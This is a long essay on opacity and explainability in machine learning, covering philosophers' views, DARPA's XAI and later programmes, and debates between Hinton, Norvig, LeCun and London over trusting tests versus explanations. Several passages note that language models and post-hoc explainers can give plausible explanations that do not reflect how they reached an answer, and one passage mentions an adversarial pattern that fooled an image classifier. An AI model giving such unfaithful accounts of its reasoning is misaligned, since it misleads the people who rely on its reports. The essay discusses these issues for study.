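If people need to know more about a network than they can take in, a simpler model of it might help. For example, researchers can train a small decision tree to imitate a network's outputs and then read the tree. Páez argues that such a tree can give people understanding even though it does not describe the network accurately, because understanding does not require every part of a representation to be true.

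A subway map moves stations and straightens tunnels, but passengers can plan a journey with it because the lines and interchanges are correct. An engineer can use Newton's physics, which is strictly speaking false, to work out why a bridge collapsed. Páez calls such models "true enough" for a purpose, a phrase borrowed from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. The ideal gas law is another example, since it assumes that molecules rarely collide.

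Some falsehoods do prevent understanding. A man who thinks vandals burned down his house, when the cause was faulty wiring, does not understand why it burned down. The engineer's case is different because physicists know that Newton's errors are far too small to matter for bridges. Users of a simplified model need similar information about where it fails, so Páez requires that it be as faithful as possible to the original and that its limits be made clear. He also asks that its intended users be able to understand it, and complains that researchers had hardly studied how long they take to do so.

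He writes about how people understand an AI system, whereas Sullivan writes about how they use one to understand something else. Anyone who wants to use the decision tree to learn about the disease has to rely on both steps. Suppose the tree agrees with a network on 90 of 100 scans, and the network is right about 90 of them. If the tree differs from the network only where the network is wrong, the tree is right about all 100. If it differs only where the network is right, it is right about 80. Even perfect agreement would not show that the two use the same features. The tree may be true enough to predict what the network will do and still be a poor guide to the disease.

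### Hypotheses about knots and earthquakes

Scientists can avoid much of this difficulty by using a network to find a hypothesis and then testing it without the network. Duede describes this with an old distinction in the philosophy of science between the context of discovery (how someone came upon an idea) and the context of justification (the reasons for accepting it). In his view, opacity matters mainly when people treat a network's output as a finding in its own right.

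In the knot case described earlier, the mathematicians still had to work out for themselves how a knot's signature was related to the three geometric quantities they had picked out. From these they defined a new quantity, which they called the natural slope, and conjectured how it was connected to the signature. Then they constructed unusual knots that broke the conjecture. The version they finally proved says that there is a constant c such that, for every knot of the kind they were studying (hyperbolic knots),

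|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume ÷ (injectivity radius)³

The volume and the injectivity radius both measure the space around the knot. The theorem limits how far twice the signature can differ from the slope, and the limit depends on those two measures. The network's predictions had held for most of the knots in a test set, whereas the proof covers every hyperbolic knot and gives reasons that a mathematician can follow. Duede considers the objection that the mathematicians had to interpret the network to find the important quantities, and replies that they could have tried combinations of inputs one by one, which would only have taken longer.

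His other case concerns aftershocks. Geophysicists had good rules for how large aftershocks get and how quickly they die away, but were poor at predicting their locations. Researchers divided the ground into small blocks and trained a network to predict which would have an aftershock within a year of the main earthquake. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the existing theory scored 0.583 and the network 0.85.

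The researchers then compared the network's map of probabilities with maps of known physical quantities. Three quantities that geophysicists had not thought relevant accounted for nearly all the variation in the network's predictions. One was the maximum change in shear stress, the force that pushes rock sideways, and another was a criterion for when a material gives way under stress. None of the three was among the network's inputs or outputs. Duede says the revised theory is supported by physical principles and its own predictions, so nobody has to know whether the network represents these quantities internally.

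He may give the network too much credit here. Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo later reported that a far simpler statistical model, which anyone could read, predicted the aftershocks about as well. The network's high score was therefore not a sign that it had found something too complicated for a readable model. Their result doesn't make the physical quantities irrelevant, and it fits Duede's view that the justification for those quantities never depended on the network.

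### Protein shapes without an account of folding

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Duede gives protein folding as an example of a result that people cannot fully evaluate because the reasons for it lie inside an opaque network. Biologists often want the predicted shape itself, not just a hint about where to look.

They do have other ways to check it. In a long-running contest, competitors use protein sequences to predict shapes that laboratories have determined but not yet published. The contest is a demanding held-out test, though Duede thinks a test score alone is usually not enough. If a particular protein matters enough, a laboratory can also determine its shape by experiment, and the prediction then plays the same role as the conjecture about knots.

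A correct shape from AlphaFold can help biologists understand what a protein does. If the protein has a pocket that fits a certain drug molecule, they can begin to explain why the drug binds there, using the predicted shape and chemistry they already knew. AlphaFold predicts shapes extremely well, but its predictions don't show the steps by which the chain folds or why it settles into that shape and not another, so it has added little to what biologists know about how proteins fold.

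LeCun calls predicting protein structure major progress and says the next step is designing proteins with chosen properties. A good enough predictor can help, because designers can try out many changes and keep the ones with the best predicted results. They could end up with a useful protein and little idea why it works, which would be a clear case of what Zittrain calls intellectual debt.

### Networks that stand in for simulations of the universe

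Cosmologists often use a network to replace part of a calculation they already understand. Their simulations use well-understood equations to follow how gravity pulls matter into galaxies. They can change the density of matter and rerun the simulation to see whether the result still looks like the real universe. LeCun explains that running these simulations at full scale would take too much computing. Researchers can instead simulate a small cube in detail, train a network to predict what happens inside it, and use the network to cover a much larger region.

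The philosopher Helen Meskhidze argued in *Can Machine Learning Provide Understanding?* (2023) that cosmologists who use networks alongside such simulations gain understanding. According to Doboszewski and Elder's *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), her reason is that the simulations already contain the physical features that matter for how large structures form. The explanation comes from the physics, and the network makes it practical to ask many more what-if questions. Her argument is good support for Sullivan, because the link between the simulation and the universe does not depend on anyone reading the network.

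An opaque network helps less when it has to find a relation that nobody knew. Doboszewski and Elder describe a study by Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues, who used 2,000 simulated universes and about a million galaxies. Their model could estimate the density of matter in a whole universe from a single galaxy, to within about 10 per cent. But a model trained on galaxies from either of two families of simulations failed on galaxies from the other. The two families may differ in some basic way, but because the network is opaque, the researchers could not easily tell what it had learned. Without an explanation for the surprising correlation they found within each family, they could not tell whether it holds for real galaxies.

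### Opaque tools and opaque theories in black hole imaging

The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio dishes around the world to make images of black holes. There are few dishes, so the data have gaps and many different pictures would fit them. Imaging algorithms fill the gaps by making assumptions, for example that the picture is smooth. The astronomers compare images made by different methods to find out which features to believe. A ring keeps appearing, but the positions of the bright spots on it change with the method, so they trust the ring and disregard where the spots are.

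Analysing the data takes years. The team's 2019 image used observations from 2017, and results from the 2021 observations appeared only in 2025. Doboszewski and Elder think astronomers could use opaque networks to speed this up if the training data covered a wide range of physical possibilities and the team kept track of any bias the method introduced. They also want the network tested on objects that astronomers have already studied by other means. If it is used to go beyond what earlier methods could see, its results should agree with those of independent methods. These conditions concern reliability, as a reliabilist would want, and none of them involves explaining the network.

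The PRIMO method shows why independence matters. It produced an image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 that was about twice as sharp as the original, using the same 2017 data. PRIMO had learned from 30,720 simulated snapshots how fine detail tends to go with coarser structure, and it used this to add detail too fine for the telescope to resolve. It passed several tests, including one in which a version trained on random blobs could still reconstruct black hole images, though less efficiently. Doboszewski and Elder still hold that conclusions drawn from the extra detail are not reliable. The simulations assumed current theories of black holes and a mass that astronomers had based partly on the earlier image, so the sharper ring partly reflects those assumptions and is not independent evidence for the theories.

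The worst opacity they found was in astronomers' simulations of hot gas swirling round Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way, and it had nothing to do with machine learning. To understand the black hole, astronomers compared the simulations with 11 facts drawn from observations, such as the size of the source and how quickly it flickers. None of the standard simulations matched all 11, though two matched the nine that did not concern changes over time. Six simulations with less common assumptions appeared to succeed, but each failed at least one comparison when the astronomers ran it for longer.

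Nobody can say what is wrong. The simulations may leave out some physics, a measurement may be mistaken, or the computer may be introducing numerical errors. The astronomers know the equations they started from, but they cannot trace a particular failure to a particular assumption. This strongly supports Räz and Beisbart's side of the argument, because here opacity directly prevents people from understanding the object they are studying.

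The astronomers use the imaging network as part of the telescope, so it only has to produce the right picture, which other methods can check. They use the simulation to explain why the picture looks as it does. An explanation has to show which physical conditions make a difference, and a simulation does not show that if nobody can account for its successes and failures. Doboszewski and Elder note that Sullivan writes about models as representations of their subject, which they think does not quite suit imaging algorithms. Her claim that opacity is tolerable seems safest for models that people use as instruments.

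### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

In all these cases, people got their understanding from proofs, physics or experiments outside the network. Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for it inside the network of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. If its network contained ideas that grandmasters didn't know, people might be able to learn them.

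The researchers looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that set some positions apart from others. They kept patterns that seemed absent from human games and that another program could learn from examples, which suggested they were teachable. They then gave puzzles based on each pattern to a handful of chess grandmasters, who first tried them unaided, then studied AlphaZero's moves, and finally attempted new puzzles of the same kind. The grandmasters did better on the new puzzles than on the first ones.

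The players had evidently learned something from the network, though with so few of them, some of the improvement might have come from practice or from luck in which puzzles they received. The score recorded whether they found AlphaZero's moves, which a player can do without being able to say what the positions have in common. The lessons consisted of examples, much like a chicken sexer's training. A grandmaster who can now play such positions well may have acquired tacit knowledge. If he can also say what AlphaZero's move achieves and when it would be a mistake, he understands the idea and can explain it to a student who has never seen the program play.

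## DARPA's third wave and the case for explainable AI

An intelligence analyst who uses a black box has to decide whether to act on its latest output. Unlike the grandmasters, she is not usually hoping to learn a new idea from it. From 2017 to 2021 DARPA ran a research programme called XAI, on the theory that explanations would help people like her decide well. The head of the office that ran it also thought that machine learning, as it then stood, was only a stage in the history of AI.

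### Launchbury's three waves

John Launchbury, who directed an office at DARPA, divided the history of AI into three waves in *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence*. The first was handcrafted knowledge, in which experts wrote down what they knew as rules. For the tax program TurboTax, lawyers and accountants turn the tax code into rules, which the program applies to a customer's figures. Such programs reason well about the facts they receive, but they cannot learn and are poor at perceiving the world. When DARPA invited teams to race driverless cars across 150 miles of desert in 2004, no car got further than eight miles. The cars' vision systems could not tell whether a dark shape ahead was a shadow or a rock. A year later five cars finished, and Launchbury gives most of the credit to machine learning.

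Machine learning belongs to his second wave, statistical learning. He explains geometrically how a neural network works. Pictures of one person's face form a cluster in the space of all possible pictures, and the clusters for two people may wind round each other like the arms of a spiral. Each layer of the network stretches and squashes the space a little, until the clusters separate cleanly.

Launchbury called these systems "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable". One captioned a photograph "A young boy is holding a baseball bat", a description he thought no human would ever have given. Another recognised a panda correctly, but classified the picture as a gibbon with 99 per cent certainty after an engineer added a pattern designed to fool it and too faint for people to see. This shows that a network can assign very high confidence to an absurd answer, but because the pattern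 was designed to fool the network, the example is little evidence of how often ordinary pictures cause such mistakes.

Launchbury hoped for a third wave, contextual adaptation, in which systems would build models that explain what they encounter. When a second-wave network classifies an animal as a cat, the only explanation it can provide is that "cat" came out with the highest probability. Launchbury wanted a system that could point to the ears, the paws and the fur. He also expected such systems to need far less data. A network might need 50,000 or 100,000 examples to read handwriting well. A program with a model of how a hand forms each digit might need only one or two, because it could compare a new mark with the movements that produce a four or a nine.

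The answer about the cat is more informative than a probability, but it would not show that the system was right, because it would fit a fox just as well, as would the programmer's rule about ears and whiskers.

### Why an average score does not settle a particular case

DARPA's argument for explanations started from the people who would use the systems. Gunning (2016), who managed the programme, described two such users in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a briefing for researchers who might apply for funding. An analyst searching a huge collection of video and other data has to decide which of the machine's recommendations to report or pursue. An operator who sends autonomous aircraft on missions has to decide which future tasks to give them. Gunning argued that AI systems would be of limited use to such people as long as the systems could not explain their decisions.

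Suppose a network flags 100 video clips as showing trucks being loaded, and tests have shown that 80 per cent of its flags are correct. If the analyst has time to follow up only 70 clips, that figure doesn't help her choose which ones. Picking at random, she would expect to find 56 real cases. Now suppose an explanation shows that the network responded to the trucks in 70 clips and to shadows on the ground in the other 30. She knows that trucks are better evidence of loading than shadows, so she follows up the 70. If 66 of those are real, and 14 of the other 30, she finds ten more real cases than she would expect from picking at random.

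The example depends on the explanation being faithful, which many explanations may not be. The analyst might have got the same benefit from a test record that gave separate results for clips with strong shadows, but only if the testers had thought of shadows beforehand. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, point out that the data such systems analyse can also come to differ from the data they learned from. An explanation could reveal a new kind of mistake the first time an analyst encountered it.

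Gunning listed the questions that a user of an ordinary machine-learning system is left asking, and that the programme was meant to let her answer:

- Why did the system do that?
- Why didn't it do something else?
- When does it succeed?
- When does it fail?
- When can I trust it?
- How do I correct an error?

Only the questions about why concern the reasons for a particular decision. A user could in principle learn from a good enough test record when the system succeeds and fails, and so when to trust it. DARPA's definition of explainable AI was similarly broad, covering systems that can explain their rationale, describe their strengths and weaknesses, and give users an idea of how they will behave in future. An operator who knew only that an aircraft's vision system fails over water at midday could judge better when to rely on it than one who knew only its average score.

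Knowing the reason for the failure would still help her in conditions nobody had tested. If the cause is glare, she can expect trouble over snow as well, but if the network was trained on few pictures of water, snow may be no problem. The ability to answer such what-if questions distinguished understanding from bare knowledge earlier, though here the questions are about the machine instead of the world.

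### Eleven teams, two problems and three strategies

DARPA issued its call for proposals in 2016. Gunning expected to fund eight to twelve development teams, at roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year each. He wanted each team to combine specialists in machine learning with specialists in how people use computers. The work began in May 2017 with eleven development teams. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator.

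The teams worked on two problem areas that matched Gunning's two users. In data analytics, systems classified events in images, video and text. In autonomy, systems learned by trial and error to control simulated vehicles or play strategy games. Five teams worked only on data analytics, three only on autonomy and three on both.

DARPA had three technical strategies in mind. One, which it called deep explanation, was to modify neural networks so that they learned features people could recognise or generated explanations themselves. A team at the defence contractor Raytheon BBN matched individual neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars. Its system could then give an object's two wheels and handlebars as its reason for classifying the object as a bicycle.

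The programme also funded interpretable models. The University of Texas at Dallas used models that combine logical rules with probabilities to recognise what people were doing in cooking videos. This family of models includes decision trees. The university's interface was meant to let users correct the model and add their own knowledge.

The remaining strategy, model induction, was to experiment on an existing model and infer a simpler one that behaved similarly. Charles River Analytics, a research company, systematically included or removed concepts that people would recognise and recorded how the output changed. From this it built a model of cause and effect and turned it into a written account for the user. It tried the method on a network that detects pedestrians.

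A Rutgers University team explained a model's inferences by showing users a few examples that best represented them, without stating reasons. Oregon State University built tools for people deciding whether to accept a game-playing system for use. Its user studies are discussed later.

DARPA assumed that more accurate models tended to be harder to explain. Gunning's briefing included a graph of predictive accuracy against explainability, with neural networks at the most accurate and least explainable end and decision trees at the other. Gunning and Aha wrote that the best-performing methods were often the least explainable. DARPA wanted new techniques that would make models easier to explain without losing much performance.

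Gunning labelled the graph notional, and it did not plot measurements of real systems. If accurate models do tend to be opaque, as the graph suggested, research on explaining them is worth funding. But the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin later argued that users could have a readable model instead if it would do the job equally well.

### What the experiments measured

Gunning and Aha held that an explanation had to help people, so researchers had to judge it by running experiments in which people used it, not just by examining the model. Their evaluation plan had four conditions. In three of them, participants would do a task with the explainable system and see an explanation for everything it did, only some of the explanations, or none. In the fourth, a control group would use one of the best available systems that had not been designed to explain anything.

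Comparing full explanations with none, on the same system, isolates the effect of the explanations. The partial condition helps show which parts of them matter. The control group is needed because a team might have weakened its system to make it explainable. If people did better with explanations than without, but worse than the control group, the explanations would have made up for only part of the loss.

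The evaluators planned to measure whether people found an explanation satisfying, whether they could predict what the system would do next, how well they performed the task, and whether they trusted the system at the right times. An explanation can score well on some of these measures and badly on others. Suppose a system is right about 80 of 100 clips and gives a persuasive explanation for every answer. Users might rate the explanations highly and accept all 100 answers, including 20 wrong ones, some of which they would have caught without the explanations.

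None of the plan's four conditions replaced the explanation with a description of when the system had succeeded and failed. This omission matters for the dispute with those who prefer tests, because an experiment with this design could show that explanations were better than no explanations, but not that they were better than a good test record.

Gunning and Aha wrote that explanations had substantially improved people's performance in initial studies by the research institute SRI International. At Rutgers, well-chosen examples made people reason more accurately about how a model treated unfamiliar images and helped them judge when to trust it on familiar ones. The developers were testing their own systems at an early stage, and the article gives no effect sizes.

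### The 2021 retrospective

When the programme ended, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues reviewed it in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program: A Retrospective* (*Applied AI Letters*, 2021). About 12,700 people had taken part in the teams' studies. The review concluded that there was no universal solution, because different users need different explanations. A doctor would likewise explain a diagnosis differently to a colleague and to a patient.

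People generally preferred systems that explained their decisions over systems that gave decisions alone. In some studies, explanations helped most when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual, the situations in which DARPA had hoped they would help. Other teams found that explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough for people to need them, and that the effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse.

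The retrospective gives no single estimate of how much explanations helped across all the studies. Without one, or a full set of results on a common scale, readers cannot tell how large the typical benefit was or how often explanations did harm, though an average over tasks as different as flying simulated aircraft and answering questions about photographs might not have meant much. The total of 12,700 participants shows how much work the teams did, but it combines separate studies and is not the sample size of one experiment.

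The programme also failed to produce the computational model of explanation that Gunning had planned. The psychologists were to summarise existing theories and turn them into software that could predict how good an explanation would be, then check its predictions against the teams' results. They produced the summary but could not build the model. A working model would have let developers compare hundreds of possible explanations on a computer before trying the best few on people. Without it, they have to find out by experiment whether an explanation suits a particular group of users and task.

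On accuracy the news was better. The retrospective reports some evidence that training a system to explain itself can also improve its performance. A plausible reason is that the explanations give the training algorithm more to correct. In the simplest version, the total loss has two parts:

total loss = loss for the answer + (weight × loss for the explanation)

Suppose a network correctly labels a picture "bicycle" because the picture contains a road. If only the label is scored, the answer counts as correct. If the training data also mark the wheels and handlebars, a network that points to the road gets a higher loss, and gradient descent pushes it towards using the bicycle itself. That should help when it is later given a picture of a bicycle in a kitchen. The finding is evidence against a fixed trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but it doesn't show that such training helps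 in general, and somebody has to supply the extra markings.

### A forecast that came true by another route

DARPA (2018) announced that it would spend more than $2 billion on the third wave, in a campaign called AI Next. Its complaints about existing systems included their lack of explanations and limited performance guarantees. The agency's director, Steven Walker, said that training had to cover every eventuality, which he called ultimately impossible.

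Much of what Launchbury had forecast then arrived through further statistical learning. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in 2020, was largely a much bigger version of its predecessor. It could attempt a new task after being given a few worked examples in its instructions, without any change to its weights. Later models can also respond to pictures. When asked why an animal is a cat, they will readily produce an answer that mentions its ears, paws and fur.

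Launchbury had predicted these abilities but was largely wrong about where they would come from. He expected systems to need few examples because they would have a model of how the world produces the data, such as a hand moving a pen. Language models can manage with a few examples because they have already trained on an enormous amount of text. They may have formed something like contextual models in the process, but nobody designed those in, and people cannot read them off the weights. Launchbury also wanted systems that could say why they reached their answers. Language models can give a plausible explanation when asked, such as one about ears and paws, but it may not reflect how they reached the answer.

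His charge that AI is unreliable in individual cases has held up better. DARPA's *Creating the AIQ Test* (2024) acknowledged that AI had come close to human performance in writing text and playing games, but warned that slightly rewording a question could produce a completely different answer.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Same Question, Different Answers*. They took questions from two tests of factual knowledge and two of mathematics, had a language model write several rewordings of each, and discarded any that seemed to change the meaning. They gave every version to 13 models, with randomness in the answers switched off. Average accuracy typically changed by no more than five percentage points, but for up to 23 per cent of questions, the most common result across the rewordings differed from the result for the original.

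The average can stay the same because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If ten answers in a hundred go from right to wrong and ten others go from wrong to right, the score doesn't change, but whether a user got the right answer to one of those twenty questions depended on how she worded it. This unreliability on individual questions, which an overall score doesn't show, is close to what Launchbury meant.

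The study has limits. On the factual tests, a change from a wrong answer to a refusal also counted as a difference, so the 23 per cent does not consist only of right answers that became wrong. Human checkers agreed that 92 to 98 per cent of a sample of rewordings had the same meaning as the original, so a few may have changed the question. The newest models tested were GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family, both from 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since. Even so, GPT-4.1's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 94 per cent with the original wording to an average of 89.7 per cent over all the wordings.

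### From explanations to guarantees and proofs

DARPA's AI Quantified programme, which helped to fund that study, is a move towards measured guarantees. Its manager is Patrick Shafto, who led the Rutgers team in XAI. He compares current evaluations to the quizzes people give one another, and says there is no reason to expect a system to give the same answers if someone rewords the questions, let alone in real use. He wants mathematics for working out how far a test result will generalise.

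DARPA's call for proposals, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), asked for such guarantees at three levels. For specific problems, researchers have to use some of a model's results to predict its score on closely related questions they have held back. The prediction should be within 5 per cent of the actual score. For classes of problems, such as logical reasoning, the aim is to predict performance across the whole class. At the most ambitious level, researchers would predict which model design suits a given class, ideally before anyone has trained the model.

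Some teams develop the mathematics and others check it. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes the work of one checker. Kitware, a software company with a $3.7 million contract, is building a system to compare the mathematicians' predictions with the behaviour of full-scale models, including on difficult problems unlike the ones the predictions came from. Those unfamiliar problems are essential because a theory that predicts results only on similar questions would add little to an ordinary held-out test. Kitware's December 2025 account describes the plan but gives no results. DARPA planned two 18-month phases and used January 2025 as the start date for budgeting.

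AI Quantified kept some role for explanation, since DARPA also wants to know why a capability appears in some conditions and not in others. But that kind of explanation covers a model's general abilities and is mainly for whoever decides where to deploy it. The analyst with 70 clips to follow up would benefit only if the guarantees were specific enough to distinguish between her clips.

A newer programme, CLARA, again tries to explain individual answers, this time through logic. According to DARPA's *CLARA*, companies mostly attach reasoning software to a language model, which gives only weak assurance. Grosof (2026), who manages the programme, defines assurance in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* as "verifiability with strong explainability". He wants to combine learned models with logical rules so thoroughly that the system can prove each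 conclusion, step by step, in a form that non-specialists can read. Launchbury had called for much the same combination of the first two waves. Grosof rates machine learning as strong in dialogue but weak in explainability, so he evidently doesn't regard a conversation with a language model as an explanation.

Grosof's example of what rules can do is an earlier banking project, in which software checked transactions against a Federal Reserve regulation and gave a readable proof of each result. By his account, it was about a thousand times faster than the largely manual method it was compared with and produced about a hundredth of the false alarms. Regulations are a favourable case because they are already written down. CLARA has the harder goal of making systems that include neural networks fully verifiable, with no more errors than the best existing systems.

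CLARA also differs from XAI in how it tests explanations. In DARPA's CLARA *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026), one applicant asked whether logical proofs would be enough to show that a system was explainable to humans, or whether teams should plan for the ethical reviews that experiments on people require. DARPA replied that it did not expect teams to need such reviews, apart from the one doing independent evaluation. Gunning and Aha had insisted that an explanation's value lies in what it does for its users. Some of the XAI studies suggest that a proof could be correct and readable without improving anyone's decisions.

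Proofs have a further limit when part of the system learns from examples. Grosof gives the rule that a weapon should not fire at a target too close to a school bus. Software can prove that it applied this rule correctly to the objects its camera system reported. If the camera system fails to recognise a bus half hidden by smoke, the software can reach the wrong conclusion even though its proof is valid. Somebody has to test the system on buses in smoke to find out how often that happens.

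## The case for trusting tests instead of explanations

In Grosof's school bus example, tests of the camera system supplement a proof. Some of the best-known machine learning researchers would instead base trust mainly on tests and treat explanations as optional. They argue partly from how people make decisions and partly from medicine, where doctors have often used effective treatments before anyone could explain why they worked.

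### Hinton's handwritten 2 and the black-box surgeon

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, doesn't think a network's inability to give reasons sets it apart from people. In the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, he writes a 2 and asks what makes it a two. If pushed, people will name some features, he says, but he can show them other twos that have none of those features. Radiologists also reach conclusions without knowing exactly how.

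This argument resembles Polanyi's observation about faces, but is used to defend machines. But people know a good deal about the mistakes other people make, because they have similar eyes and training. A hurried clerk may read a 2 as a 7, but nobody would expect him to mistake a clear picture of a panda for a gibbon, as the network in Launchbury's example did. Hinton could answer that researchers exposed this weakness by testing the network on altered pictures, not by asking it for reasons.

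In February 2020 Hinton posted a harder case on Twitter. A cancer patient can choose between a black-box AI surgeon with a 90 per cent cure rate and a human surgeon with an 80 per cent cure rate. He asked whether the patient would want the AI surgeon to be illegal. In a reply quoted in *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average*, the AI researcher Kate Crawford said that people should talk about the other 10 per cent. If the training data contained too many white men, the AI surgeon might consistently do worse for Black people and women.

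The essay develops her reply by asking how far the two surgeons' failures overlap. Suppose the AI surgeon does well on tumours that resemble its training cases and badly on unusual ones, while the human surgeon does equally well on both. Among 1,000 patients, the numbers cured might be:

| | 800 typical tumours | 200 unusual tumours | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI surgeon | 780 | 120 | 900 |
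| Human surgeon | 640 | 160 | 800 |
| AI for typical, human for unusual | 780 | 160 | 940 |

The AI surgeon is better on average, but a patient with an unusual tumour should choose the human. The human cure rate is an average across many surgical teams, some of which may cure more than 90 per cent of their patients. *Una dicotomía engañosa y una paradoja ética* likewise calls the choice a misleading dichotomy and argues that the answer depends on how complex the cancer is and how typical the patient is.

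However, a hospital would get the numbers in the table by counting cures separately for each kind of tumour, not from an explanation, and the essay accepts that outcomes are all anyone has to go on with a black box. The table also gives no reason to ban the AI surgeon, since a ban would mean 140 fewer cures. It does show that the average alone is not enough, but somebody has to think of counting the groups separately, as with the old and new scanners.

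Hinton has since changed his mind on two related matters, neither of them about explanations. In 2023 he came to think that AI would become much more intelligent than people (Fortune, 2023). The Decoder reports that he also admitted he had been too quick to predict that AI would replace radiologists, though he still thought the general direction was right. He said he had focused too narrowly on image analysis. This bears on his argument, because a network can pass every test of reading scans and still be unable to do the rest of a radiologist's job.

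### Reasons that people produce afterwards

Hinton's example of the 2 concerns judgements for which people struggle to give any reasons. Peter Norvig, then Google's research director, doubted the reasons people do give. He spoke in Sydney on 22 June 2017, according to Axios' *The battle behind making machines more human-like* (2017). Computerworld's *Google's research chief questions value of 'Explainable AI'* quotes him as saying that people decide first and produce an explanation when asked, and that the explanation may not be the true one. He thought machine learning might do something similar, with researchers training one system to answer and another to explain the answer.

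*Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, presents the classic evidence on how people explain their own choices. In one study, researchers asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid in a row. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave its position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether position could have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often cannot observe what caused their choice, and instead offer a reason that seems plausible to them.

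Because the stockings were identical, the shoppers had no good reason to give for their choice. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people can report their reasons correctly when the real cause is easy to notice and seems plausible, as a large white mass on a scan would be. Their work shows that people can sincerely give false reasons, but it doesn't show how often radiologists do.

In *The Machines Learn But We Don't*, the statistician Roger Peng (2017) objected to Norvig's idea of a second system that explains the first. He argued that people explain one another that way because they have no good model of how the brain works. He also asked why we shouldn't use the second model itself if it is more readable, can predict what the black box will do, and is only slightly less accurate.

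This objection is strong against a decision tree that imitates a network's outputs. It doesn't apply to an explainer that is given the network's answer and only has to justify it, since such a system might never have found the answer alone. But its explanations may deserve little trust. Computerworld describes a system of roughly this kind that explained image recognition in words, and the system's developers said the explanations did not have to match its reasoning.

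*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) accepts that such explanations only approximate what a black box does, but argues that they can still make clinicians and AI more accurate together and help clinicians justify their decisions. That is quite possible, but researchers have to test clinicians with and without the explanations to find out. DARPA's teams ran such experiments, with mixed results. So even a defence of explanations has to rely on tests, the kind of evidence Norvig preferred.

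His own example was a loan. A bank may tell an applicant that it refused him because he had too little collateral. The applicant cannot tell from this explanation whether that was the real reason or whether the bank objected to his skin colour, but someone who looks at many decisions can. If the bank refuses 300 of 1,000 Black applicants and 150 of 1,000 white applicants with similar incomes, debts and collateral, the difference is strong evidence of bias, even when every refusal letter gives a respectable reason.

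Norvig said it was good to have an explanation as long as there were also checks. In the AI Podcast episode *Peter Norvig*, he preferred to talk about "trust, and validation, and verification" and not just explainability.

### Lithium and aircraft wings

Yann LeCun has defended neural networks by pointing out that people already trust their lives to things nobody can fully explain, such as aircraft wings and the lithium that psychiatrists prescribe for bipolar disorder. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, a reply to Rahimi's comparison of machine learning to alchemy, LeCun wrote that engineers have almost always built working things before anyone had a theory of them.

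Lithium is the better example, because doctors have used it for decades with good evidence that it stabilises mood, but remain uncertain how. Beyond the trial results, they also know that the kidneys remove lithium from the blood and that slightly too much is poisonous. They can therefore expect trouble in a patient who is dehydrated or has failing kidneys, and they take blood samples to catch it. Users of a scan classifier may have no such warning of when it will fail.

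With the wing, LeCun's point was that every simple account of lift is incomplete. Air flows faster over the top of a wing, where the pressure is lower, and the wing also pushes air downwards. Both statements are true, and neither is the whole explanation. But LeCun granted that engineers have an accurate mathematical model, the Navier–Stokes equations for moving fluids. For a particular wing, they can often use a much simpler formula:

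lift = ½ × air density × speed² × wing area × lift coefficient

The lift coefficient depends mainly on the wing's shape and its angle to the air, and engineers find it by testing in wind tunnels or computing the airflow. If the coefficient and the air density stay the same, doubling the speed quadruples the lift, whether or not anyone has flown that wing that fast. Engineers also know when the coefficient will change sharply, for instance when the wing tilts so steeply that the airflow separates from it.

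The wing example therefore supports LeCun against anyone who insists on an intuitive explanation. It doesn't support relying on tests alone, because the equations give engineers reason to expect the wing to work in conditions they haven't tried. The tests themselves also depend on theory. Before an airliner enters service, its makers show that the wings can bear one and a half times the greatest load they expect in flight. A wing that survives this should also survive smaller loads of the same kind, so one test covers many flights. By contrast, nobody knows how to rank medical scans so that a network's success on the hardest would guarantee success on the others.

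LeCun's historical claim is better supported. The Wright brothers designed their wings from their own wind-tunnel measurements, before anyone had an adequate theory of lift.

### Theories that trials overturned

The philosopher Alex John London argues that doctors have sometimes harmed patients by trusting explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible made breast cancer less likely to return. A series of clinical trials showed the theory was false. Researchers also expected large doses of vitamins to prevent various diseases, including cancer. But they stopped one trial early because people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene had higher rates of cancer and death than those who did not.

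London contrasts medicine with structural engineering. Engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they understand the relevant causes comparatively well. Doctors understand the body much less completely, and roughly nine out of ten drugs that enter development are never approved. London thinks that when theories are so unreliable, checking carefully that something works matters more than having a reason why it should. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models over more accurate ones a "lethal prejudice", because less accurate diagnoses lead to more deaths.

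This history is good evidence for randomised trials, in which researchers assign patients to treatments by chance and see who recovers. A held-out test measures the network's accuracy, but it cannot show whether patients do better when doctors use the network. A less accurate model might do patients more good if doctors interpreted it correctly and misread or ignored the more accurate one. London's critics have said that preferring the accurate black box could then be the lethal prejudice.

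London's principle allows test results to justify using a readable model. Researchers could give a readable model to some doctors and a black box to others, and compare how many of their patients recover. If more recovered with the readable model, that would be a reason to use it, whether or not explanations are valuable in themselves.

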